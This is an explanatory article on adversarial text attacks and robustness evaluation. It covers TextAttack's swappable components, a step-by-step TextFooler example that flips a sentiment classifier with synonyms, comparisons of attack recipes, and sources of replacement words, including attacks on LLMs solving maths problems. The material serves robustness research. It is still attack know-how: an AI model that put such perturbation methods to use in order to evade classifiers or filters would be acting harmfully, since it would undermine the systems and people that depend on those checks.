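# Adversarial attacks on text models built from replaceable parts, and what robustness evaluations measure

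## What is an adversarial text example, and what is a robustness evaluation?

An adversarial attack on a text model changes an input slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer, even though the right answer has stayed the same. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have attacked sentiment classifiers, spam filters and translation systems in this way, sometimes to find security holes and sometimes to measure how much a model's output depends on wording that should make no difference. The second use is called a robustness evaluation, in which the evaluator attacks a model many times and counts how often it still answers correctly.

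*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an open-source software library of the same name, gives a short example. A sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative, labeled the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive at 99%. TextFooler, a 2019 attack that replaces words with synonyms, changed "perfect" to "spotless", and the classifier labeled the new sentence negative at 100%, though any English speaker would call both sentences praise. The classifier was built on BERT, a pretrained language model that many text classifiers of the time used as their base.

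*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), which describes a second such library, defines the idea formally. Let f be the target model, meaning the model under attack, and let x be an input that f correctly labels y, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example is a text x′ that differs from x by a small perturbation, whose correct label is still y, and for which f(x′) ≠ y. Without the condition on the correct label, a changed output might not be an error. If the attacker had swapped "perfect" for "dreadful", for example, the output "negative" would have been correct. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) expresses the same condition by requiring that an ideal classifier return the same prediction for both texts.

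Some researchers use the term more broadly. Ian Goodfellow, who coined it, argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that an adversarial example is any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a small change to a clean one. His definition includes inputs that fail to cause a mistake. Otherwise every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare models. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reserves "adversarial perturbation" for adversarial examples made by changing an existing input. These are convenient for evaluation because the changed text can keep the original's label, whereas somebody has to label a text written from scratch.

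### Why "small" is harder to define for text than for images

Attacks on spam filters go back to at least 2004, but most of the later research grew out of work on images in 2013. To a classifier, an image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each number slightly. The size of the overall change can be measured as the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞), the straight-line length of the whole change (ℓ2), or the number of values that differ (ℓ0). The attacker looks for a change that causes an error while keeping one of these distances within a limit ε. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the original image and the altered one. TextAttack reproduces a well-known example in which faint noise makes a classifier label a photograph of a pig "airliner".

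Text can't be changed this faintly, because words and characters are discrete. There is no half-step from "perfect" to "spotless", and a reader who compares the two versions will see any change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Researchers therefore replace invisibility with a proxy distance G and require G(x, x′) ≤ ε, in the notation of *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). The inequality looks like the one for images, where a small bound on pixel distance does keep a change out of sight, but for text somebody has to decide what G should measure.

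One choice is how the text looks. The attack DeepWordBug alters a few characters and produces something like a typing error, which a human reader corrects without effort. Another choice is what the text means, as with TextFooler's synonyms. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues sort the possible requirements into four kinds and illustrate them with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

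- Meaning: "a winter's day" breaks this requirement, although only one word has changed.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" breaks it and leaves the meaning alone.
- Overlap, usually measured as edit distance (the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions between two strings): a version full of stray symbols and digits breaks it.
- Non-suspicion, the requirement that the text should not look tampered with: "Am I gonna compare thee" means the same and is grammatical enough, but no reader would take it for Shakespeare.

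The constraints an attack must respect depend on what the attacker is doing. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing a pirated document is less constrained, because the people downloading it know it has been altered and don't mind.

Preserving meaning is the requirement closest to the definition, because a text with the same meaning usually has the same correct label. An exception is the task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In practice, the opposite problem is more common: automatic filters pass texts whose meaning has changed.

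### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, can change and knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by these properties and by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data. Adversarial examples are used in evasion attacks, which happen after training, when the attacker controls only the inputs.

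Attacks are usually divided by goal into untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, and targeted attacks, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, and matters more for models that produce text. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack meant to put the term "22°C" in the output of an English-to-German translation system. The system translated "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but when the attacker changed 100 to 102, the German sentence read "über 22°C". This would count as a success if the attacker only had to avoid suspicion, but not if the change had to strictly preserve the meaning, since it alters the temperature.

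What the attacker may change ranges from single characters through words to whole sentences, and sentence-level attacks include paraphrasing as well as adding a distracting sentence. What the attacker knows about the target model comes in four levels in the classification by Zeng and colleagues:

| Level of access | What the attacker gets from the target model | An attack at this level |
|---|---|---|
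| Gradient | Its full internals, including how the output responds to small changes in the numerical form of the input | HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement characters or words |
| Score | The probability it gives each label | TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms |
| Decision | The predicted label only | SEA, which paraphrases by rule |
| Blind | Nothing | VIPER, which substitutes look-alike characters |

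Gradient access is also called white-box access, and the other three levels fall under black-box. NIST adds a range of gray-box attacks between them, such as those by an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker with little access can also build adversarial examples against a surrogate model that they control, then try them on the target. Such transfers often work, though researchers only partly understand why.

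In measurements by Zeng and colleagues, attacks with more access to the model did not always succeed more often. They ran 15 attacks against a single BERT classifier that was right on about 90% of a standard set of film-review sentences. FD, which substitutes words using the classifier's gradients, succeeded on 16% of its attempts. TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, succeeded on 90%, and SCPN, a paraphraser with no access at all, succeeded on 68%. This is partly because some attacks changed the text more than others. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, SCPN's outputs averaged 0.56 and TextFooler's averaged 0.87. A looser limit on what counts as a small change can make up for a lack of access, so robustness claims can be compared only if they state all three parts of the threat model.

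### Three measures of robustness

In a typical evaluation, the evaluator takes a labelled test set and first runs the model on the unchanged inputs. The attack then goes to work only on the inputs that the model got right, since the rest are errors already. Let N be the number of inputs, C the number the model classifies correctly before any attack, and S the number of those for which the attack finds a changed text that the model gets wrong. Then

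clean accuracy = C / N

attack success rate = S / C

accuracy under attack = (C − S) / N

The three are connected. Taking C / N out of the last expression gives (C / N) × (1 − S / C), which is to say

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and an attack has a 50% success rate. Out of 1,000 inputs, the model gets 900 right before the attack. The attack makes the model get 450 of those wrong, which leaves 450 right, so accuracy under attack is 0.90 × (1 − 0.50) = 45%.

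TextAttack's documentation includes the results of a run in which DeepWordBug attacked an LSTM (an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word) on 200 film reviews. Before the attack, the model classified 157 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

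The identity holds only if the success rate is a share of the inputs the model originally classified correctly. If a paper reports a 50% success rate as a share of all inputs, the evaluator has to subtract it from the original accuracy instead of multiplying, and the model in the illustration keeps 40% accuracy rather than 45%. The difference is easy to miss when the figures come from different papers.

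Accuracy under attack and attack success rate don't always rank models the same way. In the *TextAttack* paper, Morris and colleagues used HotFlip to attack an ordinary LSTM and a copy they had trained on examples generated by TextFooler. The attack lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 77.30% to 64.57% and the specially trained model's from 61.85% to 55.75%. The ordinary model is better by accuracy under attack, but HotFlip's success rate was about 16% against it and about 10% against the other, so the specially trained model is more robust by that measure. The training had made the model harder to attack but also worse at its task. Accuracy under attack combines these two effects, while the success rate leaves out the loss in clean accuracy. It seems best to report clean accuracy alongside either measure, so that readers can calculate the other.

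Both measures describe what one particular attack found. Robust accuracy is a stricter quantity, and it refers to no attack at all. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, define it by fixing, for each input x, the set B(x) of all the changed texts that the threat model allows. In their case these are all the versions of a sentence with at most one typing error per word. Then

robust accuracy = the average, over inputs x with correct label y, of the minimum over all x′ in B(x) of 1[f(x′) = y].

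The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is therefore 1 if the model is right on every text in B(x), and 0 if it is wrong on even one among millions.

An attack tries some members of B(x) and leaves out the rest. Whatever error it finds is a real one, but it may miss others, so

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

provided that the attack never strays outside B(x). The gap can be large, because B(x) grows exponentially with the length of the text. For an illustrative sentence of 19 words with five permitted forms of each word, the original included, B(x) has 5 to the power of 19 members, about 19 trillion. In the DeepWordBug run, where the reviews averaged about 19 words, a successful attack took an average of 32.7 queries to the model. Checking every variant is out of the question for most models, which is why most papers report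 accuracy under attack and treat it as an estimate of robust accuracy. It is an estimate that errs in the model's favour. Mathematical proof can sometimes supply a bound from the other side, called certified accuracy, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports both bounds for the same models.

The gap between accuracy under attack and robust accuracy depends on which replacements the attack proposes, which of them it rejects, and how it searches among the rest. When Morris and colleagues attacked the ordinary LSTM, its accuracy dropped from 77.30% to 2.23% under TextFooler's synonyms but only to 59.01% under an attack limited to a few typing errors, so readers can learn little about the model from either figure without knowing what the attack could do.

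## How is an attack assembled from replaceable parts?

An attack's designer must decide what counts as fooling the model, what may replace a word, which changed texts to reject, and in what order to try the rest. Morris and colleagues built the TextAttack library around the observation that a designer can make these decisions largely separately. Every attack in the library has one component for each decision: a goal function, a substitution component (which the library calls a transformation), a set of validity constraints, and a search method. A user can replace any component with another of the same kind.

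### What each component receives and returns

The substitution component takes a text and returns a list of every changed version it can produce. It does not check these versions against the goal or the constraints.

Each validity constraint receives the current text and the list of changed texts, and returns a yes or no for each changed text. A changed text has to pass every constraint. Some constraints block certain positions before any replacement happens, for example by ruling out changes to words such as "the".

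The goal function receives a text, runs it through the target model and reports whether the attack has succeeded. It also returns a number for how close the text came. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, the usual candidate score is

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where F_y(x′) is the probability that the target model gives to the correct label y. If that probability falls from 0.96 to 0.64, the score rises from 0.04 to 0.36. Other tasks need other goals. An attack on a translation system may try to lower BLEU, a measure of word overlap between two translations. The goal function for "input reduction" turns the usual aim around: the attack deletes as many words as it can while the model's label stays the same.

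The search method receives the original text and its result from the goal function. It then repeatedly obtains valid changed texts, scores them with the goal function, and selects which to change further. It stops when one succeeds or when there is nothing left to try.

Together, the substitution component and the constraints determine the search space. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define it in a form equivalent to

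S(x) = { x′ in T(x) : C_j(x, x′) is true for every j from 1 to m },

where T(x) contains all the texts that the substitution component can make out of x, and C_1 to C_m are the constraints. If a text has W words and each has k possible replacements, T(x) has (k + 1)^W − 1 members, because each word can also stay as it is and the unchanged text doesn't count. The search method has no influence on this set. It only determines which members the attack looks at.

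An attack computes scores at three points, though this division does not treat scoring as a separate component. The attack ranks positions to decide where to start, compares candidates to decide which to keep, and measures how similar two texts are as part of the constraints. The first two usually require queries to the target model, while similarity comes from a separate model or a word list. The survey by Roth and colleagues includes the scoring function in the search method. In TextAttack, the goal function computes the candidate score and the search method computes the position ranking.

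### TextFooler on a five-word review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler as a simple baseline, and the attack is short enough to run by hand. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the review "A charming and clever film" positive with a probability of 0.96. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label drops.

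| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| charming | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| and | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| clever | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.02 |

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's importance score. With only two labels, this extra term can't change how the words are ranked, because deleting a word that flips the label already lowers the original label's probability more than deleting any word that doesn't.

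The attack then removes stopwords (very common words such as "a" and "and") from the ranking. That leaves "charming", "clever" and "film", in that order.

For "charming", the attack fetches neighbours from a table of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together. Jin and colleagues take up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Suppose there are five: "delightful", "lovely", "cute", "glamorous" and "charm". A part-of-speech filter rejects "charm", which is a noun. The attack then uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, to compare the review before and after each replacement. If the similarity threshold is 0.80, "glamorous" fails with a score of 0.74 and the other three pass.

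The attack now queries the classifier with the three remaining versions. The probability of "positive" is 0.93 with "delightful", 0.88 with "lovely" and 0.64 with "cute". The classifier still labels all three versions positive, so TextFooler keeps the one with the lowest probability, "A cute and clever film". If no candidate had lowered the probability, TextFooler would have kept "charming" and moved to the next word.

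The next word is "clever", and the replacements "smart", "crafty" and "cunning" pass the filters. With "cute" already in place, they bring the probability of a positive label to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.31. Both "crafty" and "cunning" fool the classifier, so TextFooler changes its criterion. It now picks whichever of the two is more similar to the original review, even if the other gives a lower probability. If "crafty" has a similarity of 0.78 and "cunning" 0.75, the result is "A cute and crafty film", which the classifier labels negative at 0.62. The attack stops without trying "film". A reader would probably still call the sentence praise, though fainter than before.

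The run took 12 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and three for each replaced word. If "film" had two valid replacements, the words that pass the filters could be combined into 4 × 4 × 3 − 1 = 47 changed texts, of which the attack tried six. Real runs take more queries. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 per input against a BERT classifier on film-review sentences of about 20 words. They changed 16.7% of the words and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%.

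### Exchanging one component at a time

The substitution component can be replaced on its own. BAE, a 2020 attack, hides a word and uses BERT to predict what could fill the gap. The ranking stays the same because it only deletes words, so the attack again starts with "charming". Suppose BERT proposes "funny", "witty", "silly" and "dull". The sentence filter rejects "dull" at 0.78 but admits "silly" at 0.81. The classifier gives "funny" 0.94, "witty" 0.95 and "silly" 0.44, and the attack ends with "A silly and clever film" after nine queries and one changed word.

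By the usual measures, this attack is better than TextFooler. But BERT proposed replacements without "charming" in its input, so only a similarity threshold could reject words that changed the review's meaning, and "silly" passed it by 0.01.

The next version of the attack restores the synonyms and replaces only the ranking with a random order, in this case "film", "clever", "charming". For "film", the candidates "movie" and "picture" give probabilities of 0.96 and 0.95, so the attack keeps "picture". For "clever", "smart" gives 0.94, "crafty" 0.87 and "cunning" 0.83, so it keeps "cunning". It finds an error only at "charming", where "cute" lowers the probability to 0.26.

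The final text is "A cute and cunning picture". The random order saved the five deletion queries, but the attack still needed nine queries in total and changed three words instead of two. One published attack limits changed words to 40%. That limit would have let TextFooler succeed with the deletion ranking but not with the random order. The effect of a ranking therefore depends partly on the limit on changed words, even though the two look unrelated.

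### From separate scripts to shared recipes

Before 2020, researchers usually published each attack in its own code repository and tested it on their own models and data samples. To compare against an earlier attack, others often had to rebuild it, sometimes from a paper that left out small details. In TextAttack, Morris and colleagues replaced these separate implementations with attack recipes, fixed selections of components that reproduce a published attack. TextAttack started with 16 recipes, and the table shows six of them with the settings in its 2020 release.

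| Attack | Substitution component | Validity constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in a table of synonym vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, positions ranked by deletion |
| PWWS | Synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | Only the two shared rules below | Greedy, positions ranked by masking and best available replacement |
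| BAE | BERT's predictions for a hidden word | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, positions ranked by deletion |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions, including words built from fragments | At most 40% of words changed, sentence similarity | Greedy, positions ranked by masking |
| HotFlip (word version) | Words chosen using the target model's gradients | At most two words changed, word similarity, part of speech | Beam search, which keeps the 10 best texts at each step |
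| Alzantot's genetic attack | 8 nearest words in TextFooler's table of vectors | At most 20% of words changed, word distance, language-model check | Genetic algorithm with 60 texts and up to 20 rounds |

All six attacks aim to make the model output any wrong label. They also leave stopwords unchanged and never change the same word twice. The last attack comes from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, who tested it on film reviews and on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

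A row of component names doesn't fully specify an attack. BAE and BERT-Attack look similar in the table, and both measure sentence similarity with the same encoder. But BAE requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.936 within a 15-word window, while BERT-Attack accepts anything above 0.2 over the whole text.

The recipes show how little some attacks differ. A researcher only has to write a new goal function to turn TextFooler into an attack on translation systems. The library's version of Seq2Sick, an attack that tries to change every word of a translation, takes its replacement words from the same vectors as TextFooler.

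OpenAttack, the library by Zeng and colleagues, also lets users swap parts. Its genetic attack accepts a substitution component and a tokeniser, which splits text into words, as arguments.

Roth and colleagues applied the idea in their survey by sorting the components of attacks. Earlier surveys had sorted whole attacks by properties such as the size of the changed unit or the attacker's access to the model. Roth and colleagues objected that many attacks differ in a single component, so a trivial modification can move one into another category. They also extended the list of components well beyond what the library offered at the time, adding search methods that change every word at once or proceed in document order.

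TextAttack's current documentation lists 24 recipes. The additions include attacks on French, Spanish and Chinese classifiers and one called "bad-characters", which uses invisible or look-alike characters. It lets the user choose a goal for classification, translation or named-entity recognition. The maintainers advise against comparing recipes directly. Recipes differ in their constraints, so a higher success rate could come from looser constraints as well as from a better search method or a better source of replacements.

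### Where the components depend on one another

Some combinations of components don't work. TextAttack's greedy search with a position ranking works only with components that swap or delete words, and the search method behind "bad-characters" works only with substitution components written for it. In TextAttack's code, HotFlip's substitution component requires the target model's word vectors and gradients, so an evaluator can't use it on a model that returns only labels or probabilities.

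Other dependencies produce no error message. PWWS ranks a position partly by the best score that any replacement there can achieve, so TextAttack's code for this ranking calls the substitution component and the constraints before the search begins. If a researcher replaces WordNet with another synonym source, the order of the positions can change too, and the experiment no longer isolates the effect of the source. TextFooler's deletion ranking doesn't have this problem.

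**Tokenisation.** Models and attacks often split text differently. Early implementations discarded the original text after splitting it and made replacements in the fragments, which could turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack keeps the original text in an object that all its components share, and passes plain strings to the target model, which does its own splitting. But when an attack ranks words by gradient, the model computes gradients for its own fragments, so the library has to match these fragments to words and average the gradients for each word.

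**Stopwords.** Jin and colleagues don't let TextFooler replace stopwords, in order to protect grammar. The list in TextAttack's TextFooler recipe, taken from the public TextFooler code, includes "not", "no" and "nothing", so the attack also can't reverse a sentence's meaning by removing a negation. But the list also includes "empty" and "least". If a review calls a film empty, TextFooler can't replace the word that probably matters most, and the model may look more robust on that input than it is.

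TextFooler can't change the same word twice. Once it has replaced "charming" with "cute", it can't go back and try "lovely", even if "lovely" would work better with a later replacement. Without this rule, a word could drift far from the original through a series of replacements that are each close to the last. Some attacks allow a limited number of repeated changes. TextAttack's improved genetic algorithm, for example, can replace the word at one position up to five times by default.

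A similarity constraint can compare a candidate with either the original text or the current, partly changed text. In Jin and colleagues' paper, the sentence similarity filter uses the current text in the pseudocode but the original text in the prose description. TextAttack's recipe follows the pseudocode.

In the worked example, this choice decides the outcome. When the attack tried "crafty", it compared "A cute and crafty film" with "A cute and clever film", and the pair passed. If it had compared the new text with the original review, it would have rejected "crafty", because the similarity was only 0.78, below the threshold of 0.80. "Cunning" scored lower still. Suppose "smart" passes at 0.82. The attack would then have to keep "smart", at a probability of 0.60, and go on to "film". Replacing "film" with "picture" lowers the probability only to 0.54, and there are no words left to replace.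 The attack therefore fails, even though the classifier, synonyms and threshold are the same.

Comparing x′ with the current text also creates a problem for the formula for S(x). In the formula, each constraint compares x′ with x, so x alone determines which texts are in the set. If a constraint uses the current text instead, whether x′ is valid depends on the order in which the attack made its changes, and two search methods with identical constraints may search different spaces.

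The example also differs from the TextAttack recipe, which compares windows of 15 words and, according to TextAttack's constraint code, assigns a similarity of 1 to any text shorter than the window. The recipe's sentence filter would therefore have accepted "glamorous" in a five-word review, as it would any other substitution.

**Cached queries.** Genetic and similar searches often return to a text they have already tried, so TextAttack stores the target model's outputs and reuses them. In a separate paper on the library's design, Morris and colleagues ran two such attacks on 100 inputs to a BERT sentiment classifier. Alzantot's attack made an average of 1,029 queries per input, 736 of them served from the cache. A particle swarm attack, which also evolves a group of texts, made 3,745, with 3,080 served from the cache. If a query budget counts only calls that reach the model, the first attack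 uses 293 queries and the second 665. Counting every request gives figures between three and six times as high.

**Crossover** in a genetic algorithm combines two partly changed texts, the parents, into a new one that takes some words from each. Suppose a ten-word text may have at most two changed words. If the first two words are changed in one parent and the last two in the other, both parents are valid, but a child that inherits all four changes is not. Yoo and colleagues found that the original implementations of the genetic and particle swarm attacks didn't check the constraints after such steps, so these attacks could use texts that the greedy attacks had to reject. They added the check to their own versions. TextAttack now performs it by default, but its recipe for a faster genetic attack turns the check off.

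### Published and reimplemented results

Morris and colleagues compared the success rates of their recipes with those in the original papers. The results date from 2020 or earlier and are for LSTM and BERT classifiers.

| Attack | Target model and data | Published success rate | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | LSTM, film-review sentences | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| TextFooler | BERT, film-review sentences | 86.7% | 88.7% |
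| TextFooler | BERT, news topics | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| TextFooler | BERT, long film reviews | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Alzantot's genetic attack | LSTM, long film reviews | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| BAE | BERT, film-review sentences | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, news topics | 72.5% | 83.4% |
| Particle swarm | BERT, textual entailment | 78.9% | 91.8% |

On film-review sentences, TextFooler comes within two percentage points of the published figures. Elsewhere the gaps are often above ten points, as large as many of the improvements researchers have claimed for one attack over another. The published figures came from different copies of the target models, and Morris and colleagues tested only 100 of the long film reviews instead of 1,000 because some attacks would have taken more than four days.

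They give reasons for the results of three attacks. The genetic result comes from the faster version, whose language-model check compares each change with the original word instead of the previous replacement. This is stricter, so they expected a lower success rate. Their particle swarm attack has more synonyms to choose from because it merges three synonym sets, while the original used one for each dataset. For BAE, they point out that the original LSTM targets used word vectors adjusted for synonyms and theirs did not, which should make theirs easier to fool with synonyms from such vectors. This explanation seems incomplete because BAE takes its replacements from BERT. Its success rate also rose by 13 points against a BERT target, which the LSTM's vectors can't explain.

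On textual entailment with BERT, TextFooler's success rate was similar in the original paper (95.5%) and in TextAttack (96.3%), but the share of changed words fell from 18.5% to 7.2%. TextAttack joins the two sentences of an entailment pair into one text, while the attack edits only the second, so part of the fall may come from dividing the number of changed words by a larger total.

People who reimplement an attack also have to choose between the paper and its code when the two differ. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, but the developers of TextAttack found a looser threshold of 0.5 in the released code and used that. The same code measures sentence similarity as 1 minus the angle between two vectors, without dividing the angle by π as the formula requires. With a threshold of 0.5, it admits angles up to 0.5 radians,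 about 29 degrees, while the correct formula would admit angles up to 90 degrees. TextFooler is therefore much stricter about sentences than its threshold suggests. TextAttack divides by π and raises the threshold to about 0.841 to get the same behaviour.

Some recipes omit features of the original attacks. The original PWWS could also swap names of people and places, but the TextAttack recipe leaves this out because it requires the full dataset and its correct labels in advance. Recipes also change between versions. The faster genetic attack had a limit of 20 rounds in the 2020 paper and has a limit of 40 in the current code, so identifying an attack requires both the recipe's name and the library version.

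## Where do the replacement words come from, and how much does the source matter?

When the attack in the worked example used BERT's suggestions instead of synonyms, it needed fewer queries and changed one word instead of two, but it turned "charming" into "silly". Attacks can also draw candidates from dictionaries, the target model's gradients, misspellings and large language models. Each source leads to its own kind of mistake. Some mistakes produce an odd sentence with the same correct label, while others change the correct label, so the classifier's new answer isn't an error.

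The lists below show how replacement words for the review "I highly recommend it" differ by source. The WordNet candidates come from an example in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022). The other two lists are illustrative.

| Source | Candidates for "recommend" | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | commend, urge, advocate | "urge" belongs to another sense of the word |
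| Nearest word vectors | suggest, advise, propose, recommending | "recommending" is the wrong form |
| BERT, with the word hidden | appreciate, enjoyed, suggest, doubt | "doubt" reverses the verdict |

### Dictionaries

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense. For example, "recommend" shares a set with "commend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and another with "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. PWWS merges the sets for all of a word's senses without identifying which sense the sentence uses. One of its attacks on a news classifier changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos", and replaced "blood" with "lineage" where a scientist had analysed a politician's blood. Chiang and Lee counted about three quarters of PWWS's replacements as coming from the wrong sense. They recommend identifying the sense first and using only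 its synonyms.

Replacing a word with a synonym for the wrong sense often doesn't change the correct label. "I highly urge it" is strange English, but it is still praise, so a classifier that labels it negative has made a mistake. An evaluator who requires the meaning to stay the same would still reject the example.

HowNet, the source for the particle swarm attack, describes each sense of a word with a set of basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if one sense of each has the same units. This allows replacements that no thesaurus would list as synonyms. But because a match on any sense is enough, the attack can again pick a word that matches the wrong sense. Roth and colleagues note that some attacks add filters to prevent this, with limited success.

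### Neighbours in a vector space

Word vectors place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, which applies to synonyms but also to pairs such as "fast" and "slow" or "east" and "west". Counter-fitting adjusts trained vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler and Alzantot's genetic attack both use counter-fitted vectors. An attack can choose replacements from a fixed number of nearest neighbours, all words within a fixed distance, or only the words that meet both conditions.

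A word's neighbours don't depend on the sentence, so an attack can compute them once and store them. But they may not fit the sentence, because each word has a single vector for all its senses and a neighbour may match any of them. In a news item about a private space flight, for example, TextFooler changed "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb".

Replacing names and numbers causes a separate problem because it changes the facts in a news item, even though the topic may stay the same. In the same item, a prize of 10 million became 10 billion, and in another, about arthritis patients, Singapore became Malaysia. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports replaced proper nouns and abbreviations in the output of all the attacks it compares. It explains that names have similar vectors because writers use them in similar ways, even though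 the names aren't interchangeable.

Some words have no counter-fitted vector. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that process images and text together, uses counter-fitted neighbours where it can and a masked language model for the remaining words.

### Language models that fill a gap

BERT is a masked language model, one that predicts missing words. When an attack such as BAE hides a word w, the model ranks each candidate v by its probability given c, the rest of the sentence:

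P(v | c).

The original word w doesn't appear in this expression. "I highly recommend it" and "I highly doubt it" have the same context c once the verb is hidden, so the model returns the same list for both. If that list contains both verbs, the attack will consider replacing either with the other. Antonyms often fit the same gap because they have the same part of speech and occur in the same kinds of sentence. A grammar check can't remove them, since the new sentence is grammatical.

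The search makes this worse, because a word that really does turn praise into criticism is likely to get the best candidate score.

BERT-Attack tries to reduce the problem by leaving the original word visible. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) gives the example "I like the cat". If the attack hides "cat", "dog" fits just as well, but a model that can see "cat" tends to propose words closer to it in meaning. Leaving the word visible also takes less compute, because one run of the model gives candidates for every position, while hiding words requires a new run for each. BERT still doesn't distinguish antonyms from synonyms, so for some tasks BERT-Attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary. Chiang and Lee describe BERT-Attack as hiding the word and BAE as leaving it visible, which is backwards, so it's safer to check a study's code to see which method it used.

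Attacks also differ in how far down the model's list they go. BERT-Attack takes the top 48 words, even when only three words fit the gap well. CLARE, a 2021 attack, takes every word with a probability above 0.005, which gives 42 candidates on average. A threshold of 0.1 would allow at most nine, because the probabilities add up to 1. A shorter list tends to contain fewer bad substitutes, but it often lowers the attack success rate.

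Roth and colleagues consider masked models worth the time and memory they use, because the candidates suit the context and are seldom rare enough to catch a reader's eye. That judgement is about how natural the text looks, so it doesn't answer the objection about antonyms.

### Gradients and spelling

HotFlip can draw replacements from the target model's whole vocabulary. It uses gradients to estimate how much each replacement would increase the model's error, and proposes the words with the largest estimates. This calculation doesn't favour words with similar meanings, so the output depends heavily on the filters. Roth and colleagues call unrestricted replacement the most effective way to fool a model and expect it to damage grammar and meaning.

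Attacks that edit characters don't need synonyms. Some imitate typing errors by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Others use common misspellings, such as "acheive" for "achieve", which researchers have collected from Wikipedia and from records of people correcting their own text. Still others use look-alikes, such as "l" for "I", "d" for "cl", or a letter with an added accent. An attack can find look-alikes automatically by comparing characters' official descriptions or their pixel images.

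Readers may notice that a word has been tampered with. Swapping in a look-alike character can be invisible in one font and obvious in another. An edit can also produce a different word, as when changing one letter of "not" gives "now" and removes a negation.

### Large language models as a source

The simplest way for an attacker to use a large language model is to prompt it with a description of the task, an example with its correct label, and an instruction to write a misleading version of the example. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals. Dhole (2025) objects in *Adversarial Lens* that such rewrites can move far from the original text and may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

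Dhole instead takes candidates from the earlier layers of a language model. The model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last one produces the prediction. Dhole trained a small converter, called a tuned lens, that turns an earlier layer's output into probabilities for tokens (words or word fragments), matching the final prediction as closely as possible. The attack picks a position and a layer and replaces the original token with one that the layer predicts. A second version keeps the text up to the replacement and has the model regenerate the rest, which improves the grammar but can change the meaning further.

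Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the target and the source of the replacements. Its task was to recognise the better of two arguments, and the test set had 75 items. The attack lowered its accuracy from 0.42 to 0.34 when the prompt included a few examples, and from 0.60 to 0.57 after the model was trained on the task.

These drops amount to about six and two items. The result also depended on where the replacement came from. When Dhole tried single-token replacements from six layers at six positions, accuracy was above the original 0.42 in ten of the 36 combinations. Dhole says the changed arguments stayed close in meaning, but gives no similarity scores and reports that many replacements damaged the grammar. Dhole also didn't compare the replacements with synonyms or random words, so the experiment shows that intermediate layers can supply usable candidates, but not that they are a better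 source than a thesaurus.

*MSCR* (2025) attacks large language models that solve maths problems, using replacement words from three sources: neighbours among the target model's own word vectors, WordNet synonyms, and BERT's predictions for a hidden word. On GSM8K, a set of basic maths problems, replacing one word lowered the accuracy of 12 open models by 18.8 to 49.9 percentage points. Readers can't tell how much each source contributed, because the results are for the combined list and the attack treats the sources differently. Each source has its own filter, and the attack replaces every occurrence of a word when the candidate comes from WordNet or BERT but only one occurrence when it comes from the vectors.

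### The number of possible texts

The number of texts that an attack could produce, (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T substitutes each, grows quickly. For ten words with five substitutes each, it is

6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175.

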